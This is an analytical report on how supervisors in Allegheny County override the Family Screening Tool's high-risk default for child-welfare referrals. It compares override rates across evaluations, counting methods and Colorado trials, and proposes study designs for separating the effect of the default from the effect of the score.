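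McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, stronger penalties for rejecting advice make people follow it more often but never improve their decisions. Advice can even do more harm than no advice. They also find that, under some further assumptions and for small penalties, an algorithm should issue advice that people are penalized for rejecting less often than it otherwise would. This suggests that if Allegheny County makes its high-risk default harder to override, it should consider raising the cutoff above 18 at the same time. They also propose that the algorithm make no recommendation when it is unsure, which is close to how the AFST handles its wide middle range of scores, where there is no default.

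These results come from the main version of the model, which assumes that the worker and the designer of the algorithm want the same thing and that the worker weighs the evidence correctly. The county might reject that assumption. If supervisors give too little weight to a family's history, some friction can help, as it does in the simple model. The sign-off therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, but the county needs to show that supervisors err in the direction the friction corrects.

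### What workers say about disagreeing

In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, supervisors and screeners found the written justification for overrides tedious and saw no value in it. The tool's designers had meant it to make people slow down and reflect, and to collect feedback on scores that looked wrong. But one supervisor complained that nobody usually acknowledged these "narratives", and other workers had received replies that merely explained why the score was right. Some had stopped sending feedback. The researchers conclude that workers may sometimes go along with a flag they disagree with to avoid the extra work.

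Writing the justifications can't take up much of anyone's day. At the 2017 volume of GPS referrals, with about a quarter of them flagged and supervisors declining about four in ten of those, the whole office wrote roughly three a day. The complaints make more sense as resentment that nobody responds to what supervisors write.

The monthly count seems to matter more. No one the researchers interviewed knew of an official limit on overrides, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one worker said, describing how screeners ask whether they really have to assign a flagged referral with a minor allegation. Some said they sometimes agree with the tool against their own best judgment.

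A supervisor whose overrides are counted each month might make the first few with little worry but see the next one as risky because the total is getting high. Two identical families could then get different decisions depending on the date. Kawakami and colleagues did not test for this, but it would follow if supervisors respond to the total as they say they do. The count also doesn't distinguish sound overrides from careless ones.

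Supervisors also feel pressure from caseworkers to screen referrals out. Caseworkers have complained to one supervisor about having to investigate flagged referrals that the supervisor had screened in only because of organizational pressure. The supervisor couldn't easily explain these decisions because caseworkers don't see the score. The same supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 while the researchers watched, partly to spare the caseworkers an investigation.

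Workers also can't easily write a good argument against a label without knowing what produced it. Despite years of daily use, most of the workers knew very little about which records the model used or how it weighed them. Some of their guesses were wrong. For example, they thought that more people on a referral always meant a higher score, but having more children on it lowers the score slightly. Several asked to see the main factors behind each score. That would make overrides better informed and let a supervisor see when a family's score came mostly from a father who is in jail and has no contact with the child. One screener said workers had overridden the tool in a case like that.

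The county has not disputed these complaints. In its 2024 paper, it repeats that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The evidence comes from 13 people describing their own behavior, so it shows that staff notice the pressure and extra work, but it can't show how many investigations happened because of them.

### Workload as a competing pressure

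The workload manuscript has numbers that the interviews lack, though on a slightly different question. It covers January 2017 to November 2022, and its main analysis uses 40,647 GPS referrals. Supervisors screened in fewer referrals when the agency had more open cases, so the supervisor who spared the caseworkers was apparently not unusual. In the manuscript's estimates, 100 additional open cases were associated with about 24% lower odds of a screen-in, after adjusting for the score, the allegation, the screener, the time of year and many other factors.

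In the simple model, C is higher at a busy agency because each new investigation delays the others. That raises the threshold for investigating and counteracts the friction. The default doesn't depend on workload, so a flagged referral carries the same presumption even when caseworkers are overwhelmed.

The manuscript's main finding is that staff depart from the tool more often when workload is very low or very high. This is not a finding about overrides, because the manuscript counts a "deviation" whenever staff screen out a referral scoring 15 or more or screen in one scoring below 15. Deviations made up 36% of decisions by this measure, but they include a referral with a score of 16 that a supervisor closed when no rule prevented it.

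The evidence that deviations rise again at high workloads also looks weak. The published coefficients put the turning point at about 2,130 open cases, the largest number in the data. On those figures, deviations fell as open cases increased, with almost no range left in which they could rise again. The coefficients are rounded, so the turning point could be as low as about 1,830, which would leave room for an upturn. The agency's number of open investigations showed no clear relationship with deviation.

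If writing justifications were a serious burden, staff might depart from the tool less often on the hotline's busiest days. The manuscript finds no detectable link between the number of referrals in a day and how often staff departed from the tool. This is only weak evidence that the burden is light, because daily referrals are a broad measure of how busy the hotline was.

### "Nudges" and a stronger approach

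The county calls these rules "nudges". The department said in 2019 that it chose defaults with an override out of concern that the score would have too much power over decisions. On that account, letting supervisors override the default was a deliberate safeguard, and a certain number of overrides is a sign that it works.

In the same passage, the department then treated the overrides as a problem. It wrote that the nudges had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", meaning that staff decisions matched the tool's suggestions only slightly more often. Supervisors had screened in about 61% of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. The department said it was considering whether to take a "stronger approach" to increase agreement on very high-risk and very low-risk cases, but acknowledged that the low-risk rule was only a few months old.

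Under the simple model, there are two possible explanations for such a small effect. The friction may have been slight, or supervisors may have been so sure that many flagged families needed no investigation that moderate friction made no difference. The department's own explanation, about older children with minor-sounding allegations, fits the second better. In that case, only much greater friction would change many decisions, by making supervisors investigate families they felt confident about leaving alone.

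The department didn't say what a stronger approach would involve. It could have required a second signature from someone above the supervisor, or barred supervisors from screening out referrals with the very highest scores, which would have created the county's first mandate based on a score. Neither appears in its 2024 description of the rule, which says supervisors still have discretion to override the defaults and "do so regularly". The monthly meetings that Kawakami and colleagues heard about are a way to discourage overrides without changing the rule, but no published account connects them to the 2019 remark.

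## How often supervisors decline to investigate a flagged report

Between December 2016 and November 2018, under Version 1 of the tool, supervisors screened out 39% of flagged referrals. Between October 2019 and October 2020, they screened out 18% of the children whose families met the high-risk rule. Part of the drop comes from a change in what the researchers counted, but supervisors also seem to have become more willing to accept the default.

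### The published rates

The 39% comes from subtracting a 61% concurrence rate from 100%. The 61% appears in a footnote to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), which summarizes the first Stanford evaluation. The department's FAQ from the same month repeats the 61% and also gives a rate for the tool's first full year. The other two rates come from the second Stanford evaluation (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023).

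| Decisions made | What was counted | Exclusions | Screened in | Screened out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, "first full year" (no exact dates) | Flagged referrals | Not stated | 63% | 37% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services, FAQ |
| Version 1, December 1, 2016 to November 29, 2018 | Flagged referrals | August to November 2016 | 61% | 39% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services, evaluation summary |
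| January 1, 2015 to July 31, 2016, before any tool | 6,904 child episodes that the later rule would have flagged | Episodes that include a CPS referral | 50.77% | 49.23% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
| October 27, 2019 to October 2, 2020 | 5,113 flagged child episodes | Episodes that include a CPS referral | 81.85% | 18.15% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

To get the 49.23%, the evaluators ran the later model over records from 2015 and 2016 to find the families it would have flagged, then looked up what staff had decided. It is not an override rate, because there was no default to override in those years. The last row covers the model after the county re-estimated its weights in July 2019 (Version 3 in the county's 2024 paper).

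The sources are inconsistent on two dates. In one place the FAQ gives 61% as the figure for all of Version 1, from August 2016, but its fuller table starts in December. The 2023 evaluation's summary gives March 2021 as the end of the later period, but the evaluators stopped counting decisions on October 2, 2020, and used the remaining 180 days to follow what happened to the children.

Supervisors' compliance rate was 63% in the first year of Version 1 and 61% over both years. If the two years had similar numbers of flagged referrals, the second-year rate was about 59%. Supervisors therefore did not become more compliant as they got used to the tool.

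Supervisors still investigated flagged referrals more often than others. In the same two years, they screened in 47% of referrals in the high category, 42% in the medium category, 31% in the low category and 23% of those with no score.

In the later period, the 18% amounts to 928 child episodes, or about 19 a week. Supervisors overrode the low-risk default about as often, screening in 339 of 1,741 child episodes (19%) that the software had preset to screen out.

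A family may have been seen before its referral was screened out. About 10% of GPS referrals under Version 1 went to the unit that makes field visits, usually because there was a child under four. Under the field-screening policy, a supervisor would presumably have needed a visit before declining a flagged referral that involved a toddler. The county hasn't published how many overrides followed a visit.

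### Referrals, children and episodes

Suppose supervisors investigate a flagged referral with four children and decline another with one child. The concurrence rate is 50% if the county counts referrals and 80% if it counts children. If supervisors investigate larger families more often, the rate based on children will be higher than the rate based on referrals.

In the county's older records, the screen-in rate is higher when counted by child than by referral. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the data behind an early rebuild of the model, which covered April 2010 to July 2014. Staff had screened in 19,869 of 36,840 referrals, or 54%, and 46,503 of 76,964 child records, or 60%. Version 1 shows a similar gap. The county counted 41% of GPS referrals screened in, while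 the 2019 Stanford evaluation, over a slightly shorter period, counted 46% of children.

Perhaps five to seven percentage points of the apparent rise from 61% to 82% come from counting children instead of referrals. The true figure for flagged families could be smaller, because flagged referrals tend to involve more children.

Grouping referrals into episodes can also hide overrides. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treated a GPS episode as screened in if supervisors screened in any referral within it. A supervisor could decline a flagged referral and accept another about the same family a week later, and the episode would count as concurrence. This can't matter much, since nearly all episodes had only one referral.

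The definitions do affect the rates somewhat, though. For the same 19 months before the tool was introduced, the overall screen-in rate for children was 48.2% in the 2019 evaluation and 45.4% in the 2023 evaluation. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the later evaluation, describes the children as alleged victims, but the evaluators counted every child involved in a call, including siblings nobody had reported a concern about.

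The 39% of highest-risk cases screened out under Version 1 is much better compared with the 49% from 2015 and 2016 than with the 27% that staff screened out before the tool. Version 1 looks worse against the 27%, but the developers apparently calculated that figure from all referrals, including the abuse reports that the county must investigate, and from years before a change in state law brought in many more reports.

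### How the two Stanford evaluations worked

Both evaluations compared children referred before and after the tool was introduced, and neither was a randomized trial. Both started the "before" period in January 2015 because amendments to Pennsylvania's child protection law had just increased the number of referrals.

The first evaluation covered about 31,000 children before the tool and 34,000 between December 2016 and May 2018. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared simple averages, ran a regression that adjusted for the characteristics of the child and household, and fitted an interrupted time series to the monthly rates:

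rate in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂L + β₃(L × months since L) + β₄A + β₅(A × months since A) + error

L switches from 0 to 1 when the law changes, and A does the same when the tool launches in full. β₄ is therefore the jump at the launch, and β₅ is the change in slope afterward. The method separates a sudden effect from an existing trend if nothing else changed abruptly at the same time.

The share of children screened in fell from 48.2% before the tool to 46.2% after it. The rate had already been falling before the launch, and the fall largely stopped afterward, so the rate might have ended up lower without the tool. The adjusted regression estimated that about 53 fewer children were screened in per month, a difference that was not statistically significant.

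That evaluation reported screen-in results by age and race but not by risk category, so it can't show whether supervisors treated flagged families differently. The second evaluation can show this because it compared 31,379 child episodes from before the tool with 20,114 from the later period, using the same model and age rules to assign both groups to risk categories.

The evaluators then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the chance of a screen-in from the period, the risk category, the child's age, sex and race, earlier episodes, the month, the pandemic, truancy notices and whether the family already had an open case. They allowed the effect of the period to differ between risk categories. To get the adjusted rate for flagged families, they set the risk category to "high-risk protocol" for every child in the data, predicted the chance of a screen-in under each period, and averaged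 the predictions for each period.

| Risk group | Before any tool, unadjusted | 2019 to 2020, unadjusted | Before, adjusted | 2019 to 2020, adjusted | Adjusted change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 (19.4 to 23.3) |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.8) |
| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 (−5.9 to −1.9) |
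| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 (−7.1 to −2.1) |
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 (−10.2 to −4.7) |

The adjusted rise for flagged families is about a third smaller than the unadjusted one but still large. If the tool and the policies around it caused all of it, about 1,100 of the 5,113 flagged child episodes would have led to an investigation that staff would not have opened before. The falls in the other four groups amount to roughly 460 fewer investigations. The evaluators estimated a rise of only 1.8 points across all groups, so most of the change is not visible in the overall screen-in rate.

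These results have no control group. For other outcomes, the evaluators could check whether families in CPS cases had changed in the same way. They couldn't do that for screen-in rates, because the county must investigate every CPS referral.

### Families who already had an open case

The most serious rival explanation is a change in how the county handled new reports about families it was already working with. Before September 2017, staff typically screened these reports out, but the family still had a caseworker. From September 2017, the county screened them in for a scaled-down investigation called an "ACT". On July 1, 2019, it dropped the ACT and began opening ordinary investigations, unless the new report was essentially the same as one it had already processed.

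The rule on open cases raises concurrence without any supervisor changing their mind about a score. Suppose a mother has had an open case since the spring, and a neighbor reports in the fall that her children are home alone. In 2015, staff would probably have passed the report to her caseworker and screened it out. In 2020, they would have screened it in because of the rule, and the evaluation would have counted that as agreement with the flag.

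The evaluators report that families with open cases accounted for 12.8% of child episodes before the tool was introduced and 15.1% in the later period. They don't give the share among flagged episodes, which is probably higher because recent contact with the agency raises the score. The table shows how the result changes with this share, assuming that the county went from screening out every family with an open case to screening in every one, and that the share stayed the same.

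| Share of flagged child episodes on open cases | Others screened in, before any tool | Others screened in, 2019 to 2020 | Rise for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 79% | 19 points |
| 25% | 68% | 76% | 8 points |
| 31% | 74% | 74% | None |

A complete reversal is unlikely, because staff only "typically" screened these reports out before 2017 and could still screen out duplicates after 2019. But the calculation shows that the unadjusted 31-point rise can't be taken as the effect of the high-risk rule.

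The regression partly addresses this problem by including a term for open cases and letting its effect change between periods. The rule still affects the adjusted rate, because the averaging includes the children with open cases, about 14% of the whole sample. If the county had gone from investigating none of them to investigating all of them, they alone would account for up to 14 of the 21.4 points.

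However, the adjusted rates for the high category average over the same children, so the open-case rule should have raised them by a similar amount. Instead, they fell by 1.2 points. The rule is a poor explanation for the 22.6-point increase in the gap between the two groups. This comparison assumes that the rule affected flagged and other families about equally, since the regression doesn't let its effect vary by risk category. That seems reasonable because the rule depends on whether a case is open, not on the score.

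The rule also changed midway through Version 1's use, yet the county's concurrence rate gradually fell over those two years. Either the county left ACTs out of its count or something else lowered the rate at the same time. The FAQ doesn't explain how the county treated ACTs.

### The age condition and the better model

Version 1 had no age condition, whereas the later rule requires a child under 16. The county gave older children as one reason for overrides, so supervisors probably declined many of the referrals that this condition removed. The change should therefore have raised concurrence automatically.

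Excluding referrals with no child under 16 can't have raised the concurrence rate much. If 5% of the referrals flagged under Version 1 had no child under 16, and supervisors declined all of them, excluding them would have raised the rate from 61% to 64%. The rate would have reached 82% only if such referrals made up more than a quarter of those flagged. In 2015 and 2016, teenagers from 13 to 17 made up only 24% of all children in GPS episodes, and many of them had younger siblings.

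Chouldechova and colleagues explain that screening staff relied largely on the content of the allegation, while the original model used no information about it. Version 2 of the model added this information, so it should have flagged more families whom staff would have wanted to investigate anyway.

The figures from before the tool are evidence against this explanation. In 2015 and 2016, staff investigated 51% of the children whom the later model would have flagged, about the same as the 52% in the high category. If the new model mainly picked out families whose reports already looked serious, staff would have investigated far more of them without being prompted. Even after adjustment, the two groups differed by only three points. The 2023 evaluation also applied one model and one age rule to both periods, so changes to the model or the age rule can't explain the rise it measured.

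Staff could still have trusted a better model more. Hornby Zeller Associates, which evaluated the tool's rollout, surveyed call screeners in February 2017. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, only half were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk, and nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. The department added the allegation to the model partly because staff said it would increase their confidence. If it did, supervisors may have given the flag more weight in 2020 than in 2017, but confirming this would require a similar survey under the later version.

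### When the score arrived

Some of the overrides recorded under Version 1 may not have been decisions to overrule a score. During the staff shortage of late 2017, staff sorted some referrals by the allegation alone before those referrals received their high scores. If a supervisor had effectively decided to screen out such a referral before it was scored, it would still appear in the data as an override.

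The county then worked to shorten the delay, bringing in data entry specialists in 2018 and pushing for same-day processing in the spring and summer of 2019. According to the 2023 evaluation, this was meant to make the score more relevant for referrals that staff would otherwise probably have screened out before receiving it. By October 2019, supervisors were probably seeing more of the flags in time to act on them. This explanation fits the evidence well, because earlier scores would matter most for flagged families, and it would require no change in how supervisors weigh a flag once they see it. Breaking the rates down by how long each score took to arrive would test it, and the county has tracked those delays since 2018.

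### The pandemic and staff turnover

More than half of the later period fell after March 15, 2020, when schools had closed and referrals had dropped. With fewer reports to handle, the county may have been able to investigate a larger share of them. The remaining reports may also have been more serious, since teachers were no longer seeing children in person.

Either change should have raised screen-ins in every group, but they rose only for flagged families, and the adjusted rates fell in every other group. The pandemic is therefore a weak explanation for the pattern, though it may have changed the size of the rise. The regression also includes controls for the pandemic months, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that these are unlikely to capture the pandemic's full effects, and they didn't publish separate concurrence rates for the months before and after the schools closed.

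Turnover could also have changed how staff treated the flag. The 2019 evaluation looked separately at 11 screeners who each handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the launch. After the launch, children on their referrals were substantially more likely to be screened in than children on other screeners' referrals. Screen-in rates rose for seven of the 11 and fell for four, and the variation between them didn't change significantly. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines how the match between decisions and scores varies with a worker's experience. Replacing some of a hotline's staff could change its concurrence rate even if those who stay behave as before. As with the pandemic, though, it's hard to see why turnover would raise screen-ins only for flagged families.

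### Whether the defaults made little difference

In April 2019, the county judged that its defaults had produced only "minimal additional concurrence". Four years later, the evaluators estimated an adjusted rise of 21 points for flagged families. Both findings could be right because they cover different periods. The county reviewed Version 1 and a few months of its replacement, while the evaluators left out the period between August 2016 and late October 2019.

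The county's judgment may still have been too pessimistic. It didn't publish a pre-tool rate for the referrals that Version 1 would have flagged, so the nearest baseline is the 51% from 2015 and 2016. The 61% concurrence rate is ten points higher, even though the county's overall screen-in rate for GPS referrals fell from 45.5% to 41.4% over the same period. The comparison mixes two models, and the change in the rule on open cases may have supplied some of the gain. But the baseline counts children rather than referrals, and rates based on children tend to be higher, so the gain in referrals could be more than ten points. The county probably chose the word "minimal" because 61% was far below the concurrence it had hoped for.

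Supervisors had to override a preset decision and justify it in writing under both versions, so these requirements can't explain the rise from Version 1. The most likely causes are earlier scores, the rule on open cases and stronger pressure from management. Workers described that kind of pressure to Kawakami and colleagues, citing monthly meetings on overrides and an unspoken limit, but no published figures link the meetings to the rate.

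The evidence supports a real increase in concurrence, concentrated among flagged families and probably much smaller than the 31 points in the raw data. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the high-risk rule.

### Decisions since October 2020

No published override rate seems to cover decisions made after October 2, 2020. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its 2024 paper that supervisors regularly override the defaults, but it gives no rate there or on its current web page about the tool. The workload manuscript follows decisions to November 2022, but its deviation rate isn't an override rate.

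The 18% figure may not describe current practice. The state's bulletin on how counties may screen out GPS referrals took effect on October 3, 2020, the day after the last decision the evaluators counted. Call volumes have also had years to recover from the pandemic. The county could presumably publish a current figure without new research, because its analytics team already counts overrides for the monthly meetings.

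## What a high score does where no rule backs it

Allegheny County introduced its score and its cutoff rule together in August 2016, so comparing decisions before and after that date can't separate the rule's effect from the score's. Two Colorado counties, Larimer and Douglas, have used a similar score without a cutoff rule. Their decisions are a rough guide to what Allegheny's supervisors might do if they saw a high score and the software left the decision blank.

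### Scores without a default

Rhema Vaithianathan's team also helped develop both Colorado tools, which use Allegheny's 1-to-20 scale and predict the same outcome.

Neither Larimer County nor Douglas County tied a default decision to the score. *Better Together?*, a randomized trial in Larimer County by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports that consulting the tool was voluntary and staff faced no professional consequences for ignoring it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that Douglas County's training told caseworkers the score did not mandate any specific action. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), who worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing the tool, class the score in *Sibyl* as "auxiliary information", a looser arrangement than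 one in which a machine suggests decisions.

Douglas County required teams with access to the tool to look up the score and take it into account. One team decided to screen out a referral but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". Staff can evidently feel some pressure from a score even when no rule requires them to screen the referral in.

| | Allegheny County, since late 2018 | Larimer County | Douglas County |
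|---|---|---|---|
| Display for a high score | A high-risk notice without a number | Each child's score, with the highest most prominent | The score and the predicted placement rate |
| Preset decision | Investigate | None | None |
| Who decides | A supervisor, after a screener's recommendation | A team of about five, unanimously | A team, by consensus |
| When staff see the score | Before the decision is final | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | After reaching an initial decision |
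| Current allegation in the model | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of placement within two years at a score of 20 | 55% | 48% | 35% |

A score of 20 seems to indicate less risk in Douglas County than in Allegheny, though the percentages in the last row are not strictly comparable because Allegheny's comes only from referrals that the county investigated.

### The randomized trial in Larimer County

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The first time a household came up, researchers randomly assigned it to have scores available or not, and it kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams knew about the trial and opened the same tool for every referral, but it showed no scores for control households. Their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

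Teams investigated about 30% of referrals, and access to the scores didn't change that share. More surprisingly, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. The rate was almost flat across the scale in the control group, and it stayed almost flat when teams could see the scores. (An earlier draft reported that access slightly weakened the link between score and investigation. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that never opened the tool, and they have since excluded those children.)

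Even so, children in the group with scores seem to have fared better. They had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the control group. The evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.068), and the published standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

Grimon and Mills rely more on an index that combines six hospital measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and substance exposure. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them, which weakens the result a little. But all six measures moved in the same direction, and children whose teams tried to see a score while the tool was temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group.

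### Why high scores did not bring more investigations

If teams investigated the same share of children at each score, any benefit must have come from choosing different children to investigate. Two results support this. Children screened out by teams with scores later had less hospital-recorded harm than those screened out in the control group. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had scores, compared with 6% in the control group.

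Grimon and Mills give several reasons why a high score didn't lead to an investigation more often. Staff decide largely on what the caller has just reported, which this model doesn't use. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and within the past year the county had investigated 30% of those with the highest score. Another investigation may do little for such a child. The score predicts the level of risk, while workers may also have considered how much an investigation would reduce it.

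Whether a high-scoring child is screened in also depends on state law. Staff in Larimer County trained on the example of a child with a long record and a high score, whom the team should screen out because the current report doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. In Allegheny County, a very similar child, the 15-year-old boy with the long record, would probably face a default investigation.

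The score seems to have changed what teams discussed. When scores were available, team notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reductions in harm came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. A plausible explanation is that the score saved teams the work of adding up a family's history and left them more time to ask what had changed. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number reminded people to think about history.

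### Would a default have helped in Larimer County?

Grimon and Mills considered whether Larimer County should have added a rule like Allegheny's. They looked at children whom teams had screened out despite a score of 20, since a default would affect these children most.

In the control group, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so investigating by default might well have helped some of them. Among children whose teams could see the scores, it was only about 0.1 above average. The researchers conclude that these teams had already found most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so a mandatory rule would have added many investigations for a modest further benefit.

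The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. Few children score 20 and are screened out, and the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.070). Hospital records also miss a lot of neglect, which makes up most of the referrals that Allegheny's rule covers. And low average harm among screened-out children doesn't measure how much an investigation would have helped them.

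Grimon and Mills also simulated a much stronger rule, under which the county would investigate only the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk. They made assumptions that favored the rule, such as that no child would be worse off when it canceled an investigation that staff had chosen. For realistic benefits from investigation, the estimated outcomes were still slightly better when staff saw the score and made the decision themselves, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The simulation tested replacing staff judgment, so it provides little evidence about a default that supervisors can override.

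### How caseworkers argued with the score

Douglas County randomly chose which teams received the score. Eiermann and colleagues analyzed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings held soon after the tool was introduced, covering 207 referrals. The transcripts show what teams said when a score differed from their own judgment.

When a score matched the team's view, caseworkers accepted it without question. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but when one of these conflicted with their decision, they usually looked for a reason the tool was wrong.

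One team screened out a referral with a score of 19, explaining that the family's earlier problems "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. Another team thought a 19 was too high because the child was not malnourished, had soap and had eventually got home from school. In other cases, caseworkers pointed out that the family already had a social worker, or that the score reflected allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight.

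Some of these reasons are good, because the model did rely on history and had no access to the current report. But the caseworkers questioned only the scores they disagreed with.

Eiermann and colleagues found two referrals where a high score changed the outcome, both toward more action. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of possible physical abuse for lack of information. The score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score of 20 led them to ask colleagues to combine the two referrals into one investigation instead.

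A regression showed no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate, but it included so few referrals that it could easily have missed one. The published coefficient and standard error are compatible with anything from about 60% lower to 80% higher odds of an investigation for each additional ten points.

Douglas County teams looked at the score after they had reached a view and said it aloud, which may also have encouraged them to defend their first decision. Larimer County teams saw the score before they deliberated, and Allegheny's notice comes with an answer already selected. Douglas County caseworkers gave each other their reasons in conversation, but Allegheny would require those reasons in a written justification.

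Eiermann and colleagues report that in a larger randomized trial in Douglas County, staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. An effect this small might not have shown up in the transcripts.

### Differences other than the rule

In Allegheny County, the adjusted screen-in rate for flagged children rose by 21 points compared with the period before the tool, while in Larimer County high scores did not lead to more investigations. The counties differ in ways that could produce much of this gap even without a default, so the comparison doesn't establish that a default changes decisions while a score alone does not.

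The most important difference is probably how open cases are treated. From July 2019, Allegheny County generally investigated new reports about families with open cases, whereas Colorado's regulations let caseworkers address new concerns within an ongoing assessment. The same high-scoring child could therefore count as a screen-in in Allegheny County and a screen-out in Colorado, even if the family received similar attention in both places.

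The mix of referrals also differs. Allegheny's figures exclude abuse reports that the county must investigate, whereas 43% of the Larimer referrals included an allegation of abuse. A serious allegation against a family with no record can get a low score but still require an investigation, which would help weaken the relationship between scores and decisions. And Allegheny's model uses the current allegation, so its high scores are more likely to go to reports that already worry staff.

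A score may also have less effect when a team makes the decision. An Allegheny supervisor who screens out a flagged child has to justify doing so personally. In Colorado, five people share the decision and can reassure one another that the tool has missed something. A default might have less effect on such a team than on one supervisor.

A comparison within Allegheny County avoids most of these problems. Children in the high category, just below the high-risk protocol, were subject to the same staff, state law and model, but there was no default to screen them in. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no rise in these children's adjusted screen-in rate. This is better evidence for the rule's effect than anything from Colorado, but families under the protocol also had higher scores, and staff may respond differently to a very high score than to a moderately high one.

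There is also evidence that a score with no rule behind it can change other decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records kept their discretion, yet foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk. These are later and more serious steps than opening an investigation, so the result doesn't contradict the Larimer trial, but it does rule out any general claim that people ignore scores unless a rule backs them.

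### Comparing referrals on either side of the cutoff

A regression discontinuity design would separate the rule from the score more cleanly. It compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. Allegheny's cutoff of 18 corresponds to the 85th percentile of the model's estimates. A family at the 84.9th percentile and a family at the 85.1th should be almost equally risky, but only the latter gets the default. If x is the percentile of the highest-scoring child, the quantity to measure is

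jump = (share screened in as x falls toward 85) − (share screened in as x rises toward 85).

The comparison is invalid if workers can move families across the cutoff. Screeners choose the allegation categories and can rerun the tool with different relatives included, so researchers should first check whether unusually many referrals score just below the cutoff.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) has already used this design, apparently with Allegheny's cutoff, to study how investigations affect families. Children just above the threshold for a default investigation had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail. The paper attributes the health effects to the investigations, which implies that crossing the threshold leads to investigations that wouldn't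 otherwise happen.

Why supervisors investigate more families above the cutoff doesn't matter for the study's purpose, but it matters a great deal for separating the effect of the rule from that of the score, because the display changes at the same point. The screener sees a score of 17 just below the cutoff, but a high-risk notice with no number just above it.

The notice covers every score from 18 to 20, so it makes a borderline family look more dangerous than it is. A supervisor who believed the notice would investigate more families just above the line even if overriding took no effort. The jump in investigations at the line therefore combines the effect of the label with the effects of the default and the paperwork.

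Researchers could get around this by using data from version 1 of the tool, in which the score on the screen was not always the one that counted toward the cutoff. Two families could both appear as a 20 because of their re-referral scores, but if one had a removal score of 17 and the other an 18, only the second was a mandatory screen-in. Comparing such families would hold the number on the screen constant. Screeners would still learn something about the removal score from the flag, but much less than they learn from the change of display now. Researchers would need to leave out late 2017, when staff sorted some referrals before the scores arrived.

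The age condition in Version 2 allows another check. If a family scores 20 and the only child has just turned 16, the supervisor sees the 20 and no default applies. If the child is a few weeks short of 16, the default applies and the supervisor sees the notice instead of the score. Because the notice could also mean an 18, it should be less alarming than a 20, so a higher rate of investigation for the slightly younger children would suggest that the default caused the difference. Few referrals would fit this comparison, though, and the words "high risk" might alarm people more than a 20 does.

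An experiment would be better than either of these. The county could show supervisors the actual score on every referral that meets the high-risk rule, preselect "screen in" for a random half of the households, and require a written reason for overriding in only some of those households. This would measure the effects of the default and the paperwork separately.

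## Whether overrides are sound decisions

Even an experiment that measured how much the default changes decisions would not show which decisions were right. If supervisors now screen out fewer flagged referrals, the county may be reaching children it used to miss, or investigating families it was right to leave alone.

### What makes an override sound

An override is sound if screening out was the better choice given what the supervisor could have known at the time. In the simple model above, q is the chance that the family needs action, B is the benefit of investigating when it does, and C is the burden of an investigation. An override is sound when qB is less than C. Here q must be the chance a careful reader would estimate from the call notes and records, even if the supervisor's own estimate was different.

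A bad outcome doesn't prove that an override was unsound. With B = 10 and C = 4, a supervisor should decline to investigate a family whose q is 0.2. One in five such families will turn out to have needed action, and declining to investigate them will look like a mistake afterward.

Agreement with the score is a poor test of whether a decision is sound, because the score estimates only the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. A family can have a high chance of removal but little to gain from an investigation today, for example if a caseworker visited last week.

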